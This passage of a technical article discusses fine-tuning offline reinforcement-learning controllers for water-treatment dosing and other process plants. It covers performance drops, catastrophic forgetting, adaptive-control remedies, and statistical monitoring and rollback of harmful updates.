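Warm-up barely reduced the initial drop in these tests. WSRL's better results may come partly from its other features, which include four updates per decision and ten value networks instead of one or two. Combining old data with the offline method's restrictions cut the drop by 80% but also reduced the later gain by more than a third. That would often be a good tradeoff for a plant, since 50,000 decisions would take almost six months at the dosing plant and 500,000 nearly five years. However, results varied widely between settings, and the drop with new data only had a standard deviation of 34 points.

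To use the framework, engineers need to know how well the frozen policy performs on the real plant, because simulator results can suggest the wrong regime, as they could have at Darmstadt. The policy's own value estimates are also unreliable for this. When Li and colleagues used them to classify the settings, the predictions were right only 51% of the time, and the opposite approach performed better in 30% of cases.

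### Too much offline training

A policy can also start fine-tuning without a drop in performance and then fail to improve. One possible reason is loss of plasticity, a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for all the training data, an update based on those data can't change its incoming weights. The network then has fewer units it can use to learn a new response.

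Huang and colleagues trained policies offline in a simulated maze for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million updates, with 20 repetitions overall. All four versions performed about equally well before fine-tuning. But as offline training continued, the share of active units fell, and so did the gains from later fine-tuning. The policies trained for one or two million updates hardly improved.

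This comparison alone doesn't show that inactive units caused the problem, because longer training also changed the value function. Huang and colleagues found stronger evidence by keeping the value function and training a new policy network to copy the old one's actions. They froze half of the new network's units at their initial values during the copying, then released them for fine-tuning. This method, REFIT, raised the total score by 35% with implicit Q-learning and 20% with Cal-QL.

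REFIT did not always help. On one simulated running task, Cal-QL scored 65 without REFIT and 51 with it. Also copying the value function into a new network caused a pronounced drop in performance when fine-tuning began, so engineers should be especially cautious about resetting the value function.

The simplest precaution for a plant is to stop offline training once performance on held-out data or in a simulator levels off. Engineers can also copy the policy into a new network offline, but they would need to test the copy like any other candidate, including on recorded storms.

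### Choosing a learning rate from plant logs

All these methods also need a learning rate, and trying out several on the plant would be slow and risky.

*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) proposed running these trials in a model fitted to historical logs. Engineers train a copy of the learning program inside the model at each candidate rate, then use the rate that performs best. The model can be less accurate than a simulator used to train a policy, because it only has to rank the rates correctly.

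Coblin and colleagues applied the idea to sensor prediction at Drayton Valley. Their most successful models predict the next reading by finding the three most similar moments in the logs and using what happened next. They built five versions of each model, each leaving out a different block of the logs, then ranked the learning rates on each version and judged each rate by its worst rank. They would therefore choose a rate that came second or third in all five versions over one that came first in four and sixth in the other.

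For fine-tuning, they trained a network on six months of data and built the models from another six. They then replayed real data from periods starting one week, one month and three months later. For predicting membrane pressure, small learning rates worked well on the data from one week later. On the data from three months later, the smallest rates performed worse because the network had more to relearn.

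The models did not reproduce this change. In simulation, rates of about 0.00001 to 0.0001 worked best for every period, even when the researchers started the runs from readings that matched the target month. The logs could therefore supply a reasonable general rate but not one suited to the coming season. A plant could start with a low rate and test higher ones on recent logs as conditions move away from the training data.

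Choosing a learning rate for a controller is harder, because the model must also predict the effects of doses. If the logs contain no dose above 32 mg/L, a nearest-neighbour model will simulate a dose of 45 mg/L with an outcome recorded at a lower dose. This keeps the simulated plant realistic, but it can hide the harm from an unfamiliar dose. A learning rate that looks safe in the model could therefore still cause performance to drop on the real plant.

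### What carries over from robots to plants

Most of these experiments used simulated robots that could restart after every failure. Many tasks also gave a reward only for success, so a slight change in movement could turn a perfect score into zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some initial loss may be unavoidable in such tasks. A dosing plant's reward usually changes more gradually, since a dose 1 mg/L too high wastes only a little coagulant. The initial drop may therefore be smaller, except when turbidity is already close to its limit. Engineers can also cap the loss by keeping the dose within 3 mg/L of the offline policy's, the limit described earlier, which would prevent the jump from 30 to 36 mg/L.

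Process-control studies have found that fine-tuning can help, but they provide little evidence about its first days. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated chemical reactor with a volume of 7.08 m³, then fine-tuned it on one of 6.90 m³. The fine-tuned policy did better than one that learned from scratch on the second reactor. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can be safe when the model doesn't match the plant, but they tested only a 2.5% difference in volume and did not compare the fine-tuned policy with a frozen copy. They also used PPO, which learned in a simulator without a conservative penalty, so this test provides little evidence about the drop in performance that conservative Q-learning can cause.

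Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data*, studied a case closer to that of a plant with only historical records. They simulated 1,000 past batches in a reactor where microalgae make a blue pigment, and trained a policy on them with implicit Q-learning. They then fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of old and new data, adding random variation to the nitrate feed and light intensity. Over 50 test batches, the fine-tuned policy's reward was higher and varied less than the frozen policy's.

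Wang and colleagues report performance only after fine-tuning, so an early drop could have gone unnoticed. They also used the same reactor model to create the records, fine-tune the policy and test it, so there was no mismatch between the old data and the plant. They had a lot of data, too. Each batch lasted 200 hours, so one real reactor would need almost 23 years to run 1,000 of them.

The field trial at Almería is more direct evidence. The pH overshoot there shrank after the first nightly update, so fine-tuning on a real process doesn't always begin with a visible drop in performance. However, that policy had no conservative penalty and got feedback far sooner than it would at a dosing plant.

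## Whether learning from steady operation erases the response to rare conditions

Fine-tuning can also damage a policy without any visible drop in performance. During two months of clear water, updates at the dosing plant can change the dose the policy would choose in a storm, and no measurement will show the change until a storm arrives. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data erases something a neural network learned earlier, because the new data contain no examples of it.

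### How clear water changes the storm dose

A policy with only two parameters, $b$ and $w$, shows the mechanism. Let it choose the dose $b+wx$, where $x$ is $-c$ in clear water and $+c$ in a storm. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. If the clear-water data call for a dose 2 mg/L lower, training changes both parameters, and the storm dose falls by

$$2\times\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}\ \text{mg/L}.$$

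With $c=1$, the storm dose doesn't change. With $c=0.1$, the policy's inputs are almost the same in the two conditions, and the storm dose falls by 1.96 mg/L. Training on storm readings would raise the dose again, but the data contain none.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar two-parameter policy that has to walk along a line, pick up an apple and walk back. The policy was already trained for the return trip. Learning the outward trip destroyed the return skill when the inputs for the two trips were too similar, or when the apple was so far away that the policy rarely reached it. In a neural network, thousands of parameters affect both conditions, so engineers can't calculate the damage with a formula like the one above.

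The mix of readings in the training data determines how often the drift is corrected. Suppose storms account for 2% of readings, about a week a year spread over ten storms. If training uses random batches of 64 readings, 27% of the batches ($0.98^{64}$) will contain no storm readings. That does little harm by itself, because other batches contain two or three. A replay buffer with no storms left in it is more dangerous. A buffer that holds the last 30 days loses its last storm halfway through a 60-day dry spell, and every batch in the second half comes from clear water. With ten storms a year arriving at random, a 30-day buffer would contain no storm 44% of the time.

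At the Almería reactor, new data gradually replaced the old PID records in the controller's buffer. The eight days of operation were too few, and the frequent disturbances that Gil and colleagues describe made them too varied, to test whether this replacement causes forgetting.

Drinking-water plants have much longer quiet periods. In midwinter, the river that supplies the Alberta plant studied by Janjua and colleagues runs clean and cold under ice. The spring thaw then raises the river's flow, turbidity and organic content, and early-summer rain and mountain snowmelt bring second and third surges. A policy fine-tuned every night from December to March would train on clear winter water for about 120 nights, just before the hardest weeks of the year. Other conditions are frequent but brief. The plant washes its filters several times a day, for only a couple of minutes each time.

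### What happened to adaptive controllers in quiet loops

Control engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. Suppose the right dose is 25 mg/L plus 1 mg/L for each NTU of river turbidity, which comes to 30 mg/L in clear water at 5 NTU. A constant dose of 30 mg/L fits the clear-water data equally well, and so does 20 mg/L plus 2 mg/L for each NTU. But in a storm at 20 NTU, the three rules give 45, 30 and 60 mg/L.

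To tell such rules apart, a program needs data with persistent excitation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the standard definition. Let $\phi$ be the list of signals that the parameters multiply, here the number 1 and the river's turbidity. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length $T$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\top}d\tau\ \ge\ \alpha I\qquad\text{for every } t,$$

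where $I$ is the identity matrix. In other words, the signals in every window must vary enough to determine every combination of parameters. If the river stays at 5 NTU, they don't. Raising the constant by 5 and lowering the slope by 1 leaves the clear-water dose unchanged, so the data can't rule it out.

A controller can hold its target without persistent excitation, which is why the problem stays hidden. It can lead to three kinds of trouble.

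Parameter drift occurs when a small, lasting disturbance keeps pushing a controller's parameters in one direction. The update rule accumulates error, much as a PID loop does, so the parameters can grow without limit. In a simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), an adaptive controller regulated its outputs very well under a persistent disturbance while its parameters grew without bound.

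Estimator wind-up affects programs that deliberately discount old data. A common method, recursive least squares with exponential forgetting, multiplies the weight of each past reading by a factor such as 0.999 at every step. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that the method works well with persistent excitation but can fail without it. The estimate of any parameter combination that the new data don't test becomes less certain, and its sensitivity to the next relevant reading grows by a factor of $1/0.999$ at each step. Over a 60-day dry spell with 288 readings a day, the sensitivity would grow about 30 million times. The first storm reading, including its noise, could then move the parameters far from their correct values. Directional forgetting reduces this risk by discounting old data only where new data replace them.

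Bursting is a sudden oscillation in a loop that has been quiet. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a simple example with a target of 1:

$$y_{t+1}=\theta_0y_t+a+u_t,\qquad u_t=-\hat\theta_t y_t+1 .$$

The controller estimates $\theta_0$, but its model omits the constant $a$. The output can settle exactly on target while the estimate settles at the wrong value, $\theta_0+a$. If the estimate then stayed fixed, each small deviation would be multiplied by $-a$ at the next step, so with $a=0.9$ the swings would die out slowly. With the learning settings in one of Åström's examples, this steady state becomes unstable once $a$ exceeds about 0.95. The swings grow until they carry enough information to correct the estimate. The swings then die down, the estimate drifts back towards the wrong value, and the cycle repeats. Åström also shows that random noise in the parameters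 can cause bursts without this cycle.

A dosing policy that changes once a week wouldn't oscillate like this within minutes. But its response to storms could drift in the same way, unnoticed during a dry spell, and cause a large error at the first storm.

### The classical remedies

The remedies for Rohrs's example also help in quiet loops. One is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) adds one to a nonlinear controller. A dead zone prevents drift caused by noise but leaves small real errors uncorrected. With a dead zone of 0.02 NTU, the dosing program would ignore a dose that was wrong by about 1 mg/L. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2023) combines a dead zone with stronger damping and proves that the gain can't drift,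 however large the disturbance. The proof covers systems where the disturbance enters at the same point as the control action, so it doesn't cover a plant with 30 minutes of dead time.

Leakage, which pulls each parameter back towards zero, can itself cause forgetting. When the loop is quiet and the error is near zero, only leakage still changes the parameters. At 1% a day, it would remove about 45% of a parameter's value over 60 quiet days. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that leakage leaves a control error that depends on the unknown parameters, so engineers can't calculate it in advance. A neural-network program should therefore pull the parameters towards their offline-trained values instead of zero.

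Fixed bounds on the parameters also stop unlimited drift, as they did in the experiments reported in *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017). That paper found no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. It suggests, among other options, running experiments without bounds to see how far the parameters move, but this would be unwise on a live plant such as a waterworks.

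The simplest rule is to stop learning when the data carry no information. Wittenmark (1986) quotes Åström's version in *On the Role of Filters in Adaptive Control*: "Do not estimate unless the data is good." At the dosing plant, a program could pause updates whenever river turbidity had varied by less than, say, 5 NTU over the past month. The policy would then not adapt to slow changes that show up in clear water, such as weaker coagulant. Engineers could instead vary the dose to make the data more informative, but this wouldn't provide data from storms.

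### Experiments on neural-network policies

Wołczyk and colleagues also ran larger experiments, in which the policy was already good at situations it rarely or never met early in fine-tuning.

One experiment in the dungeon game NetHack began with a policy trained to imitate an expert program on 115 billion recorded steps. The policy scored about 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it didn't recover. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original policy raised the score above 10,000.

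In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, researchers trained a policy from the seventh room onward and then fine-tuned it from the first room. Its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover when the policy reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

A simulated robot arm had to complete four tasks in a row, and its initial policy could already do the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions on one of the last two tasks, but its success rate there had fallen to zero. A policy can therefore partly resemble the original and still fail completely. The researchers found the same forgetting in networks of different sizes, so using a larger network does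 not solve the problem.

They compared four ways to prevent it:

| Method | What it does | What engineers must keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Penalises departures from the old policy on stored states | Old states and the old policy's actions | Best in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot, second in NetHack |
| Kickstarting | Applies the same penalty on states the policy visits now | The old policy | Best in NetHack, failed in the other two |
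| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most to the old policy | Old parameters and their importance | Worse than rehearsal in all three |
| Episodic memory | Keeps old examples in the replay buffer | Old data | Second on the robot, not tested in the games |

The difference between rehearsal and kickstarting matters most for a plant. After a month of clear water, a kickstarting penalty would compare the old and new policies only in clear water, while rehearsal would also compare them on recorded storms. Kickstarting worked best overall in NetHack, but even there it had trouble preserving the ability to solve a puzzle found only deeper in the dungeon.

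In these simulations, the policies had to relearn how to reach the later stages before they could train on them again. At a plant, storms return whether or not the policy has improved. The program therefore gets new storm data sooner, but only after the policy has dosed badly during part of a storm.

More recent experiments reveal less about rare conditions because they measure average performance. Li and colleagues (2025) define stability by comparing the lowest average return during fine-tuning with the better of the original policy and the data. Huang and colleagues (2026) study the opposite problem, networks that lose the ability to learn, and also score whole tasks. If a dosing policy lost 50 points on each storm day, and storms affected 2% of days, the average would fall by only 1 point. By the earlier calculation, detecting that drop would take about 620 independent days.

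### When engineers can discard old data

Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning works without the offline data, which seems to contradict all this. Their method replaced those data with 5,000 decisions from the frozen policy. On the robot peg-insertion task, a rival method that kept the offline data but started with an untrained policy scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes.

The two sets of results are consistent because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each policy on the same task, and the robot restarted after every attempt. The warm-up data therefore covered most of the situations that affected the robot's score. They also found that the policy changed little from the original on states that mattered during fine-tuning, but lost what they call "potentially irrelevant information" about other states. At a water plant, that information could include the right dose during a storm.

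Discarding the old data is therefore reasonable if the new data cover every condition the policy will have to handle. At the dosing plant, which has ten storms a year, the 17-day warm-up has a 62% chance of containing none. Li and colleagues advise preserving whichever is better, the policy or its data, but which is better could depend on the conditions. If the policy beats the old records in clear water but not in storms, engineers could discard the clear-water records and keep the storm records.

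### Protecting rare conditions at a plant

#### A protected store

Engineers can keep readings from storms, start-ups and equipment faults in a separate buffer that new data can't overwrite, and draw part of every training batch from it. A year of storms at the dosing plant produces only about 2,100 readings, which need almost no storage space. Each record should include the doses from at least the 30 minutes before the event, because they affect the event's first readings.

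Choosing the share of old data is harder. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0 to 25% in one simulated task, and errors on the old data grew as the share fell. If the dosing program took 8 of every 64 readings from the store, storms would have about six times their natural weight, which could worsen the clear-water dose. With one update per decision, the program would use each storm reading about once a day. After a 60-day dry spell, it could have fitted those ten storms very closely without learning much about the next one.

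A stored event also describes the plant as it was at the time. If a later delivery of coagulant is weak, the same dose will leave the water more turbid than the record shows. And the store can't contain events the plant has never had, or ones nobody recognised as unusual.

#### A penalty for departing from the old policy

Rehearsal works even if the recorded results are out of date, because it uses only the old policy's dose in each stored state. The program adds to its training objective a penalty such as

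$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\in\text{stored events}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(s))^2\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it resists change. The drawback is that it preserves the old policy's mistakes as well. Like the fixed limit around the offline policy's dose, it also resists useful changes, such as a higher dose for weak coagulant. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these methods can prevent improvement when the original policy is poor.

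Elastic weight consolidation needs no stored events during fine-tuning, which helps if a supplier can't keep a customer's data. But it estimates each parameter's importance from a sample of old data. If only 2% of that sample comes from storms, a parameter that matters only in storms will look unimportant, so engineers should also calculate importance from storm records alone.

#### Separate policies for each operating mode

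Engineers can give clear water and storms entirely separate policies and value functions, so that clear-water updates can't alter the storm policy. This goes further than Braniff and Tian, whose regions shared a value function. Giving a single network a code for the operating mode, as Janjua and colleagues did for prediction, doesn't provide this protection, because the modes still share most of the parameters.

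The storm policy then has only about a week of data a year to learn from, and it can't use anything the other policy has learned about weak coagulant. If the changeover is at 20 NTU and the river hovers between 19 and 21, the requested dose could keep jumping between 30 and 45 mg/L. Engineers could avoid this by switching to the storm policy at 20 NTU and back only below 15, with the move limit still in force. A stuck river sensor would cause the wrong policy to be selected. The number of modes can also grow quickly, since four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations.

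#### Rare-condition tests before release

The other protections reduce forgetting, but engineers still need to test whether it has occurred. Before each release, software can run the candidate controller on a fixed set of recorded storms, start-ups and faults, and block it if a dose moves outside an agreed range. This test takes little computing time and works with any learning method.

The test events must stay out of the training data, or the program could fit them. If engineers have data from ten storms, they might train on seven and test on three. Passing all three tests would be weak evidence because, even if the storms are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Simulated variations can add cases, but they also introduce the simulator's errors.

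Engineers should compare each dose with a fixed reference, so that small losses can't add up over many releases. They have to review the reference when the plant changes, because a test based on the old coagulant would block the higher dose the plant now needs. A blocked candidate may also improve dosing in clear water, and the plant goes without that improvement until engineers retrain the policy. If a program updates the running policy after every reading, there is no release to test.

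## Detecting a harmful update and rolling it back

Some harmful updates will pass every release test, because no set of stored storms covers all possible river conditions. The damage then depends on how soon someone notices the harm and how well an earlier policy can resume control.

### A hard trigger and a statistical one

A hard trigger starts a rollback as soon as a measurement gets too close to its limit, whatever the cause. A statistical trigger starts one after accumulating days of evidence that performance has fallen. A plant needs both, because a policy that always adds 3 mg/L too much coagulant may never set off the hard trigger, and a statistical trigger is far too slow to catch a policy that suddenly cuts the dose to its minimum.

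The hard trigger has to allow for dead time. In the earlier example, where a faulty policy makes turbidity rise by 0.003 NTU a minute, an operator needs a warning by 0.18 NTU. Software can wait until 0.21 NTU because it doesn't need 10 minutes to notice and decide. The withdrawal condition suggested earlier, three successive readings above 0.25 NTU, catches a slow deterioration but would be met too late here. By the third reading, turbidity would be about 0.28 NTU, and it would peak near 0.37 NTU.

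A fixed threshold of 0.21 NTU would cause too many false alarms, though. If turbidity averages 0.16 NTU with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% of normal readings exceed 0.21. A better rule projects turbidity over the dead time at its current rate of rise and starts the rollback when the projection reaches 0.30 NTU. A steady reading of 0.21 NTU then doesn't trigger a rollback, but the same reading rising at 0.003 NTU a minute does.

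The hard trigger should switch control to a simple controller that engineers trust in any conditions, such as the rule-based one at Darmstadt. The driving planner in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* always keeps a rule-based policy available and uses the learned policy only where it performs better. A statistical trigger leaves engineers more time, so they can choose which earlier policy to restore.

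### What to watch

| Signal | What a harmful update might do | What else could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the forecast for the same river conditions | Lower it | Weak coagulant, a fouled filter |
| Smallest constraint margin each day | Shrink it | A storm, a faulty turbidity sensor |
| Control effort, the total change in dose each day | Raise it through oscillation | Rapidly changing river water |
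| Override rate | Raise it | Maintenance, a new operator |
| Minimum-variance index | Raise it | A sticking valve or badly tuned pump loop |

The reward forecast adjusts for river conditions in the same way as the release test. If those conditions explain 75% of the variance, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation from 10 points to 5.

The minimum-variance index, often called the Harris index, measures how much of the variation in a controlled quantity better feedback could remove. No feedback controller can correct a disturbance until the dead time has passed, so part of the variation is unavoidable. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, give the formulas

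$$\sigma_{\min}^2=\big(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{b-1}^2\big)\sigma_a^2,\qquad \eta=1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the dead time in decisions, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the random shocks, $\psi_j$ is the share of a shock that remains after $j$ decisions, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the measurement. An index of 0 means feedback can't do better, and values near 1 mean it could do much better. If turbidity has a standard deviation of 0.03 NTU and the unavoidable part has a standard deviation of 0.02 NTU, the index is 0.56. An update that raised turbidity's standard deviation to 0.04 NTU would raise the index to 0.75.

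Engineers can estimate the index from routine data if they know the dead time. Larger shocks from the river raise both variances without changing the index, so it helps engineers tell whether poor control or worse river water is to blame. But the basic formula assumes a linear controller that isn't stuck at a limit, and a policy can score well by making large, rapid changes to the dose. Harris and Seppala also recommend replacing the variance with the mean squared error, because variance doesn't reveal when a policy is holding turbidity steady at the wrong value.

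### The CUSUM chart

The usual tool for finding a small, lasting fall is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. Let $z_i$ be the day's reward minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation. The chart calculates

$$C_i=\max\big(0,\ C_{i-1}-z_i-k\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back to zero while performance is normal. After a fall of more than $k$ standard deviations, the sum climbs instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the fall that engineers most want to find. The common setting of 0.5 therefore suits a fall of one standard deviation.

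The table uses $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, with run lengths from *XCHART Statement*, part of a SAS software manual. It assumes that daily values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Fall in average daily reward | Average days until the alarm | Reward lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 931 (a false alarm) | 0 |
| 2.5 points | 142 | 354 |
| 5 points | 38 | 190 |
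| 10 points | 10 | 104 |
| 20 points | 4 | 80 |

The chart detects a 10-point fall in about 10 days and gives a false alarm roughly once every two and a half years. Small falls cause a greater total loss than large ones because they go undetected for much longer. With the forecast for river conditions, a 5-point fall equals one standard deviation, and the chart detects it in 10 days instead of 38. Running a separate chart for each of the five signals would raise the false alarm rate to about one every six months if the signals were independent.

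Harm is most likely to begin just after a release, so engineers can start the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. SigmaXL, a software supplier, calculates that this head start cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. For a chart that looks for shifts in both directions, it cuts the average time between false alarms from 465 readings to 430. That implies a 7 or 8% chance of an early false alarm at each start. Restarting the chart this way after every weekly release would cause several false alarms a year.

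The chart also needs a baseline. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations, which would take more than three months to collect at one reward per day. A policy that changes every week never produces that many, so the baseline has to come from the incumbent controller. Self-starting charts estimate the baseline as they run, but if the update was harmful from the first day, the poor performance would become the baseline.

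### When one day resembles the next

A CUSUM chart designed for independent data gives too many false alarms when readings are positively correlated, because one bad day tends to follow another and the sum climbs without any lasting change. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, the dosing plant's chart would give a false alarm every few months instead of every two and a half years. A chart of the 5-minute readings would be useless. Even if the readings were independent, it would give a false alarm about every 931 readings, or 3.2 days, and at a correlation of 0.95 it would give more than one a day. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that the unadjusted detector always raised an alarm in tests on correlated data.

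One remedy is to divide by the long-run standard deviation, which accounts for correlation. With a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, the earlier formula gives 17.3 points instead of 10. Dividing by this larger value roughly restores the false-alarm rate, but a 10-point fall now takes about a month to detect.

Engineers can also fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones, then chart the prediction errors. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain the weakness of this method. The first prediction after a fall is wrong by the full amount. The next prediction uses that low reading, so its expected error is only $1-\rho$ times the fall. At a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95, the expected error after the first reading is only 5% of the fall.

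Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, used simulations to measure how much correlation between readings delays detection, with every chart tuned to give a false alarm about every 500 readings. Detecting a shift 1.5 times the size of the random shocks took about 5 readings in independent data, but 130 with even the best chart when the correlation was 0.9. No chart can recover information that the data don't contain, so a better forecast of the reward will usually help more than a more elaborate chart.

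### Checking every morning

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if engineers check it once, at a time chosen in advance. If they recalculate it every morning and reject the policy the first time the interval lies below 100, they will eventually reject a policy that is exactly as good as the incumbent. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however long the engineers keep checking. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 25 independent days at the dosing plant, the ordinary interval is ±3.9 points, while the interval from a confidence sequence tuned for 25 days is about ±6.1.

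*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies confidence sequences to models in use. The method raises an alarm only when the expected loss has increased by more than a chosen tolerance, so it can ignore harmless changes in the data. This is useful for a plant because the river's chemistry changes constantly, and the changes usually don't matter. The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) builds one set of confidence intervals forwards from the start and another backwards from the latest reading. It signals a change when the two sets no longer agree, so engineers don't have to know the earlier average.

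E-values are another way to keep checking whether performance has fallen. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if performance hasn't fallen. It works like the payout on a 1-dollar bet that performance has fallen. If it hasn't, someone who starts with 1 dollar and keeps reinvesting the payout has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. For normally distributed rewards, one suitable daily payout is $e_i=\exp(-z_i-\tfrac12)$.

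That bet loses money while the policy is sound, and by the time of a real decline there may be little left to win with. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting new bets over time. One version is

$$M_i=e_i\max(M_{i-1},1).$$

With the payout above, the logarithm of $M_i$ is the CUSUM statistic with $k=0.5$, before the chart replaces negative values with zero. Shin and colleagues show that, while nothing has changed, the average of $M$ at any stopping time is no larger than the average stopping time. If the alarm sounds when $M$ reaches 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 days.

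With the ordinary threshold of 5, this proof guarantees only $e^5$, or 148, days between false alarms, although the true figure for independent normal data is 931. To guarantee 931 days, engineers would have to raise the threshold to 6.8, and a 10-point fall would then take about 14 days to detect instead of 10. But with a suitable payout, they could use bounded rewards without knowing their distribution.

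Shin and colleagues don't require independent data, but correlation can still break the guarantee. The bet is fair only if each day's expected reward, given everything that came before, is at least the baseline. The expected reward may be lower on the day after a storm, so the baseline has to be that day's forecast. If the forecast is too high after storms, the guarantee fails.

### Using the pattern within a day

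A daily total discards the pattern of rewards within the day. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses that pattern to detect falling rewards for a fixed policy that works in episodes. The method uses reference episodes to estimate how much the reward at each time step varies and how the steps are correlated. Its basic test statistic, $\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$, gives noisy steps less weight, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix, and $X$ is the vector of rewards.

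Suppose the dosing plant's nighttime reward has a standard deviation of 2 points, its daytime reward has one of 9.8, and the two are independent. An update lowers each by 2 points. The daily total falls by 0.4 standard deviations, which a standard CUSUM chart would take about two months to detect. If the chart instead tracks a weighted sum of the two rewards, with the best weights, the drop is 1.02 standard deviations and takes about 10 days to detect.

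Greenberg and Mannor draw whole reference episodes at random, string them together and run the test on thousands of these sequences. They then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the sequences give a false alarm. In three simulated tasks, about 5% of runs of 30 or 50 episodes gave a false alarm. The weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty for control effort, usually within a few episodes. In one task, a test on the simple average missed the drop in performance even when the penalty had tripled.

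The method is harder to use when a plant's controller keeps learning. About 300 reference episodes gave reasonable results in one task. For a dosing plant, that would mean 300 days with an unchanged policy. Drawing whole days at random also assumes that the days are independent. The weighting could hide the most important harm, because storm hours are noisy and would get little weight. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running simpler tests alongside the method, and operators should chart storm performance separately.

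Newer methods monitor more than the reward. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) measures how well the observation and action together predict the next observation, as a share of the total uncertainty in all three. A failing sensor or actuator can weaken this link before the reward falls. In 168 trials on a simulated running robot, the paper's monitor detected 89% of disturbances, compared with 44% for a reward monitor, and its median delay was 4.4 times shorter. However, it tracked four signals and raised an alarm if any of them moved by three standard deviations, while the reward monitor tracked only one. The robot's policies were also frozen, so the trials did not test the monitor during updates. An update changes the link between observation and action by design, so even a beneficial one could set off the alarm.

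*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives a reason to keep the monitor separate from the learning program. The study covers software agents that can revise their own programs after their environment changes. In 61 failed deployments of programs with built-in checks, the checks never flagged a need for revision in 22 cases and flagged one before anything had changed in 24. A separate general monitor did better, though in one video game it raised false alarms in 25% of deployments where nothing changed. In that game, the loss from waiting three days after the monitor's alarm was about four times the loss from waiting one.

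### Did the update cause the decline?

An alarm shows that performance has fallen, but the update may not be the cause. The quickest check is to run the old policy in the background on the same readings. If both policies have output nearly the same doses since the release, the update can't explain a 10-point fall. Engineers should also check the equipment that carries out the policy's decisions, because a badly tuned pump loop can reduce performance even when the policy is good. *A practical approach for large scale controller performance* reports that Eastman Chemical, which had many thousands of control loops, found poorly performing ones alarmingly often.

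If the policies disagree, running them side by side on parallel trains shows most clearly whether the update is harmful. With the matched trains described earlier, a CUSUM chart of the difference in reward would detect a 5-point fall in about nine days, compared with 38 on a single train. The drawback is that if the update is good, half the plant goes without its benefits.

A plant with one train can alternate the two policies, as Luo and colleagues did daily in their cooling trials. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. Its main problem is carryover, where one policy's doses affect the results of the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that, with carryover, the error of a simple comparison of averages shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error can take eight times as long. Discarding the data just after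 each switch reduces this to slightly more than four times as long.

Discarding an hour of data after each switch would account for the dosing plant's dead time but not for a fouled filter. If the new policy fouls the filter on Monday, the old policy's reward drops when it runs on Tuesday, and the comparison understates the harm. Switching less often reduces this carryover but leaves fewer comparisons and more time for the river to change. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the best schedule depends on the size of the carryover and on how strongly errors in the reward are correlated over time.

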